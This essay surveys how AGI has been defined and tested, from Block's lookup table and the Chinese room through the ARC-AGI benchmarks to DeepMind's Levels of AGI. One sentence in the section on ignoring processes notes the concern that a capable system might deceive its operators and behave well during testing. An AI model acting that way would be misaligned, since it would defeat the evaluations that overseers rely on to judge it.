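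The principle that the process matters survives, along with one clear example of a process that doesn't count as intelligent. Looking for other examples, Block described a computer that answers by simulating all of a person's neurons, which need not involve any exponential explosion, and suggested that it would arguably be unintelligent too. By 2002 he had told Shieber that this went too far. The intuition that makes the lookup table seem unintelligent is much weaker when the processing is as complex as a brain's.

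### How the Chinese room differs

People often group Block's machine with the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined himself in a room, receiving written questions in Chinese, a language he did not know. He would follow English instructions for matching the characters with other characters, and send back answers that convinced people outside that they were writing to a Chinese speaker. He would not understand a word of the conversation. Searle argued that a computer running the same program would have nothing he lacked, so it would not understand Chinese either.

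Searle's argument is about understanding, and it does not depend on the program being simple. The instructions could describe any program, including one that learns and reasons, so if the argument works, it counts against all programs. Limits on memory or time make no difference. Searle accepted that a machine could understand, since he regarded the brain as a machine, but he thought it would need physical powers like the brain's, which no program could supply.

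Block disagreed with Searle. He held that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, and that his own lookup-table machine lacks intelligence only because its processing is trivial. A common reply to Searle is that he is just one part of the room, and the whole system might understand Chinese even though he does not. Shieber calls Searle's underlying premise "too woolly to argue against".

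The two arguments would lead to different definitions of AGI. Someone persuaded by Block would want to know how a program works before deciding whether it is intelligent. Someone persuaded by Searle would think no program could be enough for intelligence, and so would have no reason to look at how it works.

### Systems that agree on the test and differ elsewhere

Nobody can build a lookup table for all conversations, but building one for a fixed exam is easy, since an exam with 1,000 published questions needs only 1,000 stored answers. Critics who say that language models only approximate intelligence suspect that the models do something similar but subtler, learning patterns that work on familiar questions and fail on others.

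Suppose one program stores the product of every pair of whole numbers up to 100, and another does long multiplication. They give the same answers to every question in that range. If an examiner asks for 101 times 7, only the second program can answer.

Asking random questions is a partial remedy. Shieber calculates that if a system can answer fewer than half of all the questions in a range, its chance of correctly answering at least 75 of 100 randomly chosen ones is less than 1 in 500. With 1,000 questions and the same success rate, the chance is less than 1 in 10²⁷. But the conclusion applies only to the range from which the examiner drew the questions. The program with the stored products would score 100% on any number of random questions about numbers up to 100.

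### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be because he had discovered that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and answered other questions, such as how strongly the sun pulls on each planet. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law behind them.

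They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws, then trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues trained it briefly on new tasks and examined how it generalised. They call this an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way when the examples fit many rules. They used 100 small tasks in which the right answer depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine the orbit in Newton's theory. A network that had learned the theory should give similar answers when these quantities are similar. This network often gave similar answers when they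 were very different, and different answers when they were very similar.

They also tested the network on Newton's law of gravitation directly. They gave it the true gravitational force at 1% of the points in our own solar system and trained it to predict the rest, which it did badly. Next, they trained it on forces from thousands of simulated solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance.

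The task was possible, because when Vafa and colleagues gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples. But a search of this kind returns some formula for almost any set of numbers, so the five strange formulas are better evidence that the network's predictions followed no simple law than that the network was using those five formulas.

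Networks trained on transcripts of the board game Othello produced a similar result. The moves they ranked highest were nearly always legal. But when Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places while getting the set of legal moves exactly right. It had kept the information needed to choose a legal move but lost some of the other information about the board.

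That is still far from a lookup table, and the networks had learned a good deal about the board by training to predict moves. After further training, a transformer that had already learned to predict moves identified which player had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small experiment on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each language model a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked for the missing values. Most of the answers were poor. The models could all have stated Newton's law if asked, but they failed to recognise that it applied. All three are now old, and the experiment is too small to support conclusions about newer ones.

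### Looking inside the model

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit model's failure to the format of its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, so a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud in its internal representation. Without accurate distances, it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

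Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler simulated orbits, using continuous coordinates and adding some noise to make the predictions more stable. They varied how many past positions the network could use. They examined the network with linear probes, which test whether a simple formula can calculate a quantity from the network's internal activity. They scored each probe by R², which is 1 when the calculated values match the true ones exactly.

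| Past positions the network could see | R² for gravitational force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues infer that the network with the short view calculates forces, as Newton did, while the one with the long view fits an ellipse, as Kepler did. The ellipse-fitter made better long-range predictions because noise affected it less. A test based on forecasting would therefore favour the ellipse-fitter, even though a definition that required Newton's method would exclude it. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would cope better with situations unlike its training data.

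The table also shows why probes cannot yet confirm a mechanism. Probes can read both quantities from both networks with an R² of about 0.9 or more. A probe shows that information is present, but as Vafa and colleagues point out, it cannot identify which of several readable quantities the network uses. Researchers also have to know what to look for before they start probing.

Experiments that change the network's internal activity give stronger evidence. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They found internal activity that represented Texas, an intermediate step towards the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered Sacramento. A table of questions and answers would have no intermediate step to change. This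 is good evidence of structured computation, but only for the prompts the researchers examined, and they reported that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

To certify a mechanism, a regulator would need to know that a model relies on it across the whole range of its use, and neither kind of experiment establishes that. Probing for general intelligence would be harder still, because nobody can list the quantities that determine it, as physicists can for an orbit. Access is another obstacle. Vafa and colleagues could not run their full probe on the three commercial language models, partly because they could not retrain them. If the law required only that a probe find a certain quantity inside a model, a developer could train the model to represent that quantity without using it.

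## ARC-AGI and learning efficiency

A regulator who can't verify what goes on inside a system might instead measure how quickly it learns something new. The AI researcher François Chollet based his definition of intelligence on this idea, as well as a series of tests called ARC-AGI. He argued against measuring intelligence by results alone, an approach that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had put in its most general mathematical form.

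### Legg and Hutter's formula

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

Here π is the agent, and E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and that gives the agent rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. The sum of the weighted rewards, Υ(π), is the agent's universal intelligence.

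Legg and Hutter justified the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their emphasis on performance across many environments but rejects this justification. The weights can determine which of two agents ranks higher, and the environments people care about may not be the simple ones.

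No program can calculate K exactly for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build. Their approximation generates environments from randomly chosen programs and averages the agent's rewards.

The formula scores only results, with no term for how the agent works, how much computation it uses or what its builders taught it beforehand. Fast learners earn more because rewards count from the first move, but an agent that already knows the environment can earn more still. An impossibly large table of good moves, like Block's table of replies, could score very well.

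### Chollet's definition

Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can buy skill. With unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, they can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a chosen task, and its score then reveals little about how it would cope with a new one. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, taking account of three things:

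- Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts learning the task.
- Experience is the information it takes in while learning.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system practised. It is zero if repeating what worked in practice is enough.

For a system that reaches a given level of skill at one task, his formula comes down roughly to

efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

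The full version averages this over many tasks and many possible courses of training.

Suppose two programs learn a new card game, and each wins 90% of its games against opponents whose tactics are new to it. The task has a difficulty of 10. Both programs started with 20 units of relevant knowledge, but program A took in 30 units of experience and program B took in 480. A's efficiency is 10/(20 + 30), or 0.2, and B's is 10/(20 + 480), or 0.02, so A is ten times as efficient even though they are equally skilled.

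B's developer could cut B's practice to 30 units by writing 450 units of strategy into the program. B would then appear to learn as fast as A, but its priors would have risen to 470 units, so its efficiency would still be 0.02. If the opponents used only tactics that both programs had practised against, the difficulty would be zero, and both programs would have zero efficiency no matter how many games they won.

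Chollet's definition does not require a particular mechanism, but applying it requires knowing what went into the system as well as how it behaves. The commentary *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) praises the definition but questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it. Learning efficiency also matters less for some purposes than for others. For example, a model that can plan a cyberattack is just as dangerous if it needed a million times as much text as a human hacker to learn how.

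### Turning the definition into puzzles

Chollet's quantities depend on the same kind of complexity as Legg and Hutter's, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), tries to control them instead. Its first version is now known as ARC-AGI-1.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the input into the output in every pair. In one puzzle, the inputs contain green lines on a black background, and the rule is to fill every area enclosed by green with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell correct.

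The puzzles use basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and avoid language, so that people and machines start with similar knowledge. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from only a few examples, so remembering old answers should not help. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and that between them they solved every one.

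AI systems did much worse on the puzzles. The best score was 20% in 2019 and had risen to only 34% by June 2024, when ARC Prize, now a foundation that runs the tests, launched a prize competition. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the top score in that competition reached 55.5%, partly through programs that adapted to each puzzle during the test. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in its most expensive setting. ARC Prize (2025) regarded late 2024 as the moment when AI "moved beyond pure memorization".

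That run of o3 cost about $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 did slightly better for about $12, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC results. The survey found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in cost by a factor of more than 1,000. Although the test was based on a definition of efficiency, its score recorded only accuracy.

Small systems make this omission easier to see. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde describes training a small network from scratch in an hour and a half and scoring 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. He argues that the benchmark is still unsaturated as a test of learning from little data, if one ignores language models and systems trained on large amounts of artificial puzzle data. A test is saturated when top systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. By accuracy alone, ARC-AGI-1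 is clearly saturated. Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all score 98.5% on ARC Prize's results page.

However, a low running cost does not make a program efficient in Chollet's sense. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that scored 13% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark's second version, at $0.000035 per puzzle. The program uses pattern-matchers that its designers built in, which count as priors. The price of running it does not include that knowledge, just as the price of running a language model does not include its training.

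### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the grid format of the original but made the puzzles harder to solve by trying huge numbers of possible rules. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in a talk at the AI Engineer conference that it tested more than 400 people in San Diego. Between 2 and 10 people attempted each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved. This shows that every puzzle is solvable, but not that a typical person can solve them all.

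Leading models scored under 5% at first. The winner of the 2025 competition reached 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), the start-up Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles in December 2025, for under $8 each, by adding its own prompts and code to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC Prize's own test in July 2026.

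Some of this progress probably came from training on similar puzzles. Testers give models the grids as numbers, without mentioning colours, but ARC Prize found a model using the correct ARC colours in its reasoning. Even without revealing the answers to hidden puzzles, such training adds to a model's priors, which the test was designed to hold equal.

The 2026 competition limited computing power and did not allow internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that ran a compressed open-source model on four graphics chips for twelve hours and scored 87% on the public leaderboard. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles, which unlocked the Grand Prize, and that the best scored 91.25%.

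### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games that come with no rules and no stated goal. The solver has to find the information it needs by acting, whereas a grid puzzle provides all of it. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to discover what each control does, what counts as winning and how to get past the patrols.

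The score depends on action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs to solve a game it has never seen. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a system beats the benchmark if it is at least as efficient as people, on average, across the private games. For each level, the score is roughly

(human moves / AI moves)², up to a maximum of 100%.

If people need 10 moves, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. One critic quoted in eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* argued that ARC Prize had designed the scoring to produce low scores. Squaring the ratio of human moves to model moves does lower scores, but it probably mattered less than the critic thought, because ARC Prize later found that leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

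The Decoder reported that all leading models scored below 1% at launch. The table shows how quickly this changed and gives the main results from the earlier versions. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and determines, among other things, what the model can remember between moves.

| Date | System | Test | Score | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Best available | ARC-AGI-1 | 20% | – |
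| June 2024 | Best available | ARC-AGI-1 | 34% | – |
| December 2024 | o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | about $4,500 per puzzle |
| March 2025 | Leading models | ARC-AGI-2 | under 5% | – |
| December 2025 | Competition winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 per puzzle |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 with Poetiq's software | ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | 75% | under $8 per puzzle |
| March 2026 | Leading models | ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% | – |
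| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | $26,098 for the test |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | $18,817 for the test |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, provider's harness | ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | – |

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed a score of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6, but the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a gain of 54.9 percentage points in two months.

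ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard harness, a model has to choose which notes to carry forward. The provider's harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and compresses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work. ARC Prize now reports both scores. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies.

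The provider's harness seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because a person playing a game does not lose their train of thought after every move. OpenAI described the harness as general and said its two changed settings were not aimed specifically at ARC-AGI-3.

Chollet has a stronger case against elaborate custom harnesses. He argued that models did well only when people built scaffolding around them, and that the scaffolding contained the human intelligence. By the end of July 2026, more than a month before Astra's release, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed several custom systems that scored 99% or more on the public games, one of them for $400. In some, the developers supplied the strategy by instructing a model to write a program simulating the game, check it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. But when ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run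 code in another test, Astra wrote its own programs to read the board, predict the patrols and search for a route.

### Fewer moves than people

ARC Prize set its human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level was the median number of moves among the people who completed it. Astra used fewer moves than this baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures come from a run that scored 98.6%, using the provider's harness at the highest reasoning setting. The 99.9% score came from a run at a lower setting.

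The foundation had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, since it thought a model able to solve a game might still need much more exploration than a person. Astra's result refuted that expectation, at least for these games.

However, moves are only part of what Chollet's definition counts as experience. *ARC-AGI-3* calls it an "opinionated decision" to combine data, time, computing power and risk into a single count of moves. A model can think for a long time before each move without losing points. The full test cost nearly $19,000 at the setting that scored 99.9%, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Most of that was for their time, and the foundation estimates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity.

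The count also leaves out everything a model learned before the test. In the card-game example, B's developer made it appear to learn faster by writing more strategy into it, and extensive training on similar games could have the same effect on a model. Chollet wrote in February 2026 that he expected models to saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, and that scores would rise quickly if large companies targeted it. OpenAI's statement about its harness leaves open how much the model practised on similar games during training. People also bring years of experience to the test, including with video games. Astra learned these games in fewer moves than most people, but the result does not show whether it learns more than they do from the same total experience.

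### What ARC Prize concluded

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era". ARC Prize noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

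This was consistent with ARC Prize's statement at the test's launch that saturating it would not prove AGI. But Semafor had reported in the spring that, according to the foundation, the test would signal when AGI arrived, and Chollet had said then that any rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. One can accept that Astra made such progress and still doubt that it is AGI.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of claims about language models, was impressed that Astra built symbolic models of the games. He thought the key question was how robust those models were, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Despite Astra's high score on a test of learning, he still wanted evidence about mechanism, and he complained that outsiders knew little about how the system worked.

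The test still separates models when ARC Prize uses its standard harness. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with that harness, GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 49.8%, although Argon scored 97.5% with its provider's harness. Nobody has yet claimed the $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 either. The best competition entry scored 72.56%, using less computing power than Astra had.

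ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 and aims to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether AI can create new ideas, which the foundation calls the "invention gap".

### Better measurement or a new goal

ARC-AGI-2 kept the original definition and type of puzzle, and mainly made it harder for developers to get a high score by using more computing power. ARC-AGI-3 fixed a larger flaw by finally including a form of efficiency in the score, but it also tested exploration and choosing goals, which the grids had never required. A model excellent at inferring rules from examples could therefore do very well on ARC-AGI-2 and fail ARC-AGI-3 without having become any worse at what the earlier test measured.

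Inventing new ideas is even further from learning a skill efficiently. ARC Prize can reply that invention is one of the skills people have, so its definition of AGI already covers it. Before Astra existed, the foundation had also named open-ended innovation as something only humans could do, so it did not add the requirement in response to Astra's score.

ARC Prize deliberately looks for tasks that people can do and current AI cannot, so a low score at launch is almost guaranteed and is weak evidence of how far away AGI is. The time AI takes to reach a high score is more informative. AI took about five years on ARC-AGI-1, a little over a year on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. Aguilera Briones warns that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. The change from grids to games weakens that objection somewhat, but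 both are small, artificial worlds with definite solutions.

The definition is also hard to use as a milestone, because ARC Prize has never named a score that would count as AGI. The competition can pay prizes at 85% because everyone agreed on that threshold in advance. If a contract or law paid out or imposed a duty "when a system learns any skill as efficiently as a human", someone would have to choose the skills, decide which prior training counts, and set a pass mark.

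## DeepMind's Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) comes closer than ARC Prize to setting a pass mark for AGI. It grades a system by comparing its performance with that of skilled adults over a wide range of tasks, regardless of how the system works. The paper starts from nine earlier definitions, which also serve as a short history of the idea.

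### Nine definitions since 1950

The oldest of the nine definitions is the Turing test, which is behavioural. Morris and colleagues reject it because language models could already pass some versions in 2023, and because it often shows how easy people are to fool. The next is strong AI, John Searle's 1980 term for the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and understands things. Searle attacked this view with his Chinese room argument. As a definition, strong AI depends on what goes on inside the machine.

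Mark Gubrud introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. Morris and colleagues treat the comparison with the brain's complexity as a condition on process. But Gubrud also wrote that such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious. He cared whether they could replace people in tasks such as running a factory or planning a battle, because machines, unlike people, would not get tired or resist being sent to war. His definition still mixes behaviour and mechanism, since the word "complexity" would exclude a simple machine that did the same work, but it is less mechanistic than Morris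 and colleagues suggest.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote *Levels of AGI*, came up with the term "AGI" in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's earlier work, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). He suggested it to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title. They popularised the idea of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which they described without mentioning the brain.

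In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term AGI as a reaction against single-purpose projects such as Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov. She also explains why most definitions leave out physical skills. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. Once it was clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks. Researchers left out physical skills partly because they were hard to build, which is not evidence that those skills take no intelligence.

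The other five definitions concern tasks, learning or economic value:

- Murray Shanahan (2015) described an AI that is not specialised but can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can.
- OpenAI's charter (2018) describes systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.
- Gary Marcus (2022) described a flexible, general intelligence at least as resourceful and reliable as a human's. He proposed five tests, including understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs.
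- Mustafa Suleyman (2023) proposed "artificial capable intelligence", to be tested by giving an AI $100,000 to turn into $1 million within several months.
- Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig (2023) took generality as the key property and concluded that the language models of the time were already AGI.

None of these five definitions specifies a mechanism. Shanahan's includes learning, which is a process, but an examiner can test for it by setting a new task and watching whether performance improves. So Morris and colleagues count learning as an ability.

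### Six principles

Morris and colleagues draw six principles from the survey:

1. Define AGI by capabilities, not processes.
2. Include both generality and performance. This is their answer to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, since a model that attempts every kind of problem but is often wrong does not perform well enough.
3. Require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help.
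4. Count what a system could do, even if nobody has deployed it. Otherwise a legal ban on using a system would stop it from being AGI.
5. Test with tasks that people value in real life, even if other tasks are easier to score. Morris and colleagues call this ecological validity.
6. Describe a path with several levels instead of a single endpoint, as engineers do for self-driving cars.

The fourth and fifth principles can conflict. Morris and colleagues estimate that DALL-E 2, an image generator released in 2022, was an expert system in theory but perhaps only competent in practice, because most users could not write prompts that brought out its best work. The expert rating is correct under the fourth principle, but they also want benchmarks to approximate performance in actual use, which would favour the lower rating.

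### The case for ignoring processes

One reason for the first principle is that most earlier definitions already concerned what a system accomplishes. What a machine can do is also much easier to measure than whether it thinks, and it matters more for judging the machine's effects on the world. Scientists have no agreed test for whether a machine is conscious, so a definition like Searle's is impractical. Finally, the transformer networks behind modern language models succeeded without learning as people do, so AGI probably doesn't require a brain-like process. Morris told Scientific American that how these models reach their answers raises "important scientific questions", but that the team wanted to "acknowledge the practicality of what's happening."

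The argument from measurement only partly supports the principle. If nobody can test for a process, a definition that depends on it is useless for now, but the process may still matter. Nobody could find out what stars were made of before the nineteenth century, but that didn't make their composition unimportant. Morris and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, where they write that advances in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, may make process-based measures possible and relevant to future definitions.

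The success of transformers is good evidence against requiring one particular process, but it does not show that every process should qualify, and Block's lookup table is a reason to doubt that.

The argument about effects is the strongest, because it would still hold if interpretability were perfect. A translator who loses work to a machine is no better off if the machine doesn't really understand the text. However, people also need to predict what a system will do in untested situations, and how it works is evidence about that. Mitchell points out that a machine that does well on the bar exam can't necessarily do what a person with the same score could. Morris and colleagues themselves worry that a very capable system might deceive its operators in pursuit of the wrong goal, and such a system might also behave well during a test. The definition can therefore reasonably leave out processes,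 but evaluators should still consider them when deciding whether a system meets it.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes AI's uneven abilities to missing brain functions, such as metacognition and lifelong learning, that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. It argues that current benchmarks largely fail to measure them. This is not a decisive objection to defining AGI by behaviour, because if these functions shape behaviour, a good enough behavioural test should reveal their absence. But Morris and colleagues consider metacognition essential to AGI, and a test suite assembled from existing benchmarks might not measure it.

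### The grid

The scale has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. The table gives the levels and some of the examples from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, a service that passes tasks to people |
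| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (superintelligence) |

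"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to earn that level in the general column. The leading language models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so their overall rating was Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best matches most earlier ideas of AGI.

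*Levels of AGI* attaches no duty or payment to any level, though it predicts job losses at Expert AGI and the most extreme dangers at the two highest levels. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses the scale to limit the scope of DeepMind's safety planning, covering systems up to Exceptional AGI and leaving the new risks of superintelligence for later work. DeepMind decides when to add safeguards against misuse by testing for specific dangerous capabilities rather than by level.

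### Placing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Within a few weeks, the blog post *AGI is Here* declared the model AGI, using a list of abilities that its author would have given in 2018, including novel reasoning, planning and achieving goals. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* concluded, partly by applying DeepMind's levels, that the leading systems of early 2026 were not AGI.

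Todd judged these systems better than any human at reading text and recalling information, which is Level 5 performance. He considered them experts at coding tasks that take several hours and at mathematical and scientific questions with known answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly found that leading models beat PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. But Todd thought they were worse than nearly everyone at projects longer than about two days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and bad at running a vending machine while someone tried to scam them and at learning from more than about a week of experience.

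Suppose a benchmark contains 100 tasks: 70 are coding problems and questions with known answers, and 30 are long projects and difficult negotiations. If Opus 4.6 performs as Todd describes, it reaches expert level on most of the tasks and qualifies as Expert AGI. If the proportions are reversed, the same model fails most of the tasks and qualifies only as Emerging AGI.

Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong in the benchmark, what share of them a system must pass, and whether any are compulsory. They write that a system must reach a level on "most" tasks, but also that the required share will probably be very high, though not 100%. If it were 90%, Opus 4.6 would fail both versions of the benchmark. It would also fail if learning from long experience were compulsory. These stricter readings fit the paper better, given its emphasis on metacognition. Under them, Opus 4.6 is an Emerging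 AGI with some superhuman skills.

Later models have become better at learning. GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than most people, although a short game is a much easier test than months in a job. The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, calls Astra "competent AGI", which is DeepMind's name for Level 2. But Forrester uses its own definition, which only requires a system to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. On DeepMind's grid, a system effective in only one domain is narrow.

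It is easier to show that a system has not reached a level than that it has, because failing a few ordinary tasks may be enough to rule it out. Legg has since suggested how to show that a system has reached one, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI, the lowest step on his newer scale, can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. A system would have to pass a full suite of such tasks, and then teams of people with access to every detail of it would spend months looking for a weakness. The teams could study its inner workings to decide where to look, but the criterion would still be what the system can do.

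### A separate scale for autonomy

A very capable system need not act on its own, so Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately. At level 0, a person does everything. At level 1, AI is a tool for minor subtasks, such as checking grammar. At level 2, it is a consultant that does substantial work when asked, such as summarising documents. At level 3, it is an equal collaborator. At level 4, it is an expert that leads the work while a person gives feedback, and at level 5, it is a fully autonomous agent.

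Greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but not necessarily desirable. A driving instructor may still want a car with no automation after fully self-driving cars become common. The risks also change with autonomy, and include over-reliance on tools, mass job losses caused by AI that acts as an expert, and agents that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

In 2023 Morris and colleagues thought that full autonomy would probably require Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. The word "agent" now covers much less capable systems. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". A program could meet that definition while performing far below the 99th percentile at most tasks.

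### Degrees of generality

The grid has only two columns for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees, and that people need to know how general a system is in order to forecast its effects. They propose six grades:

| Grade | What the system can do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G.0 | No task in any domain | – |
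| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo |
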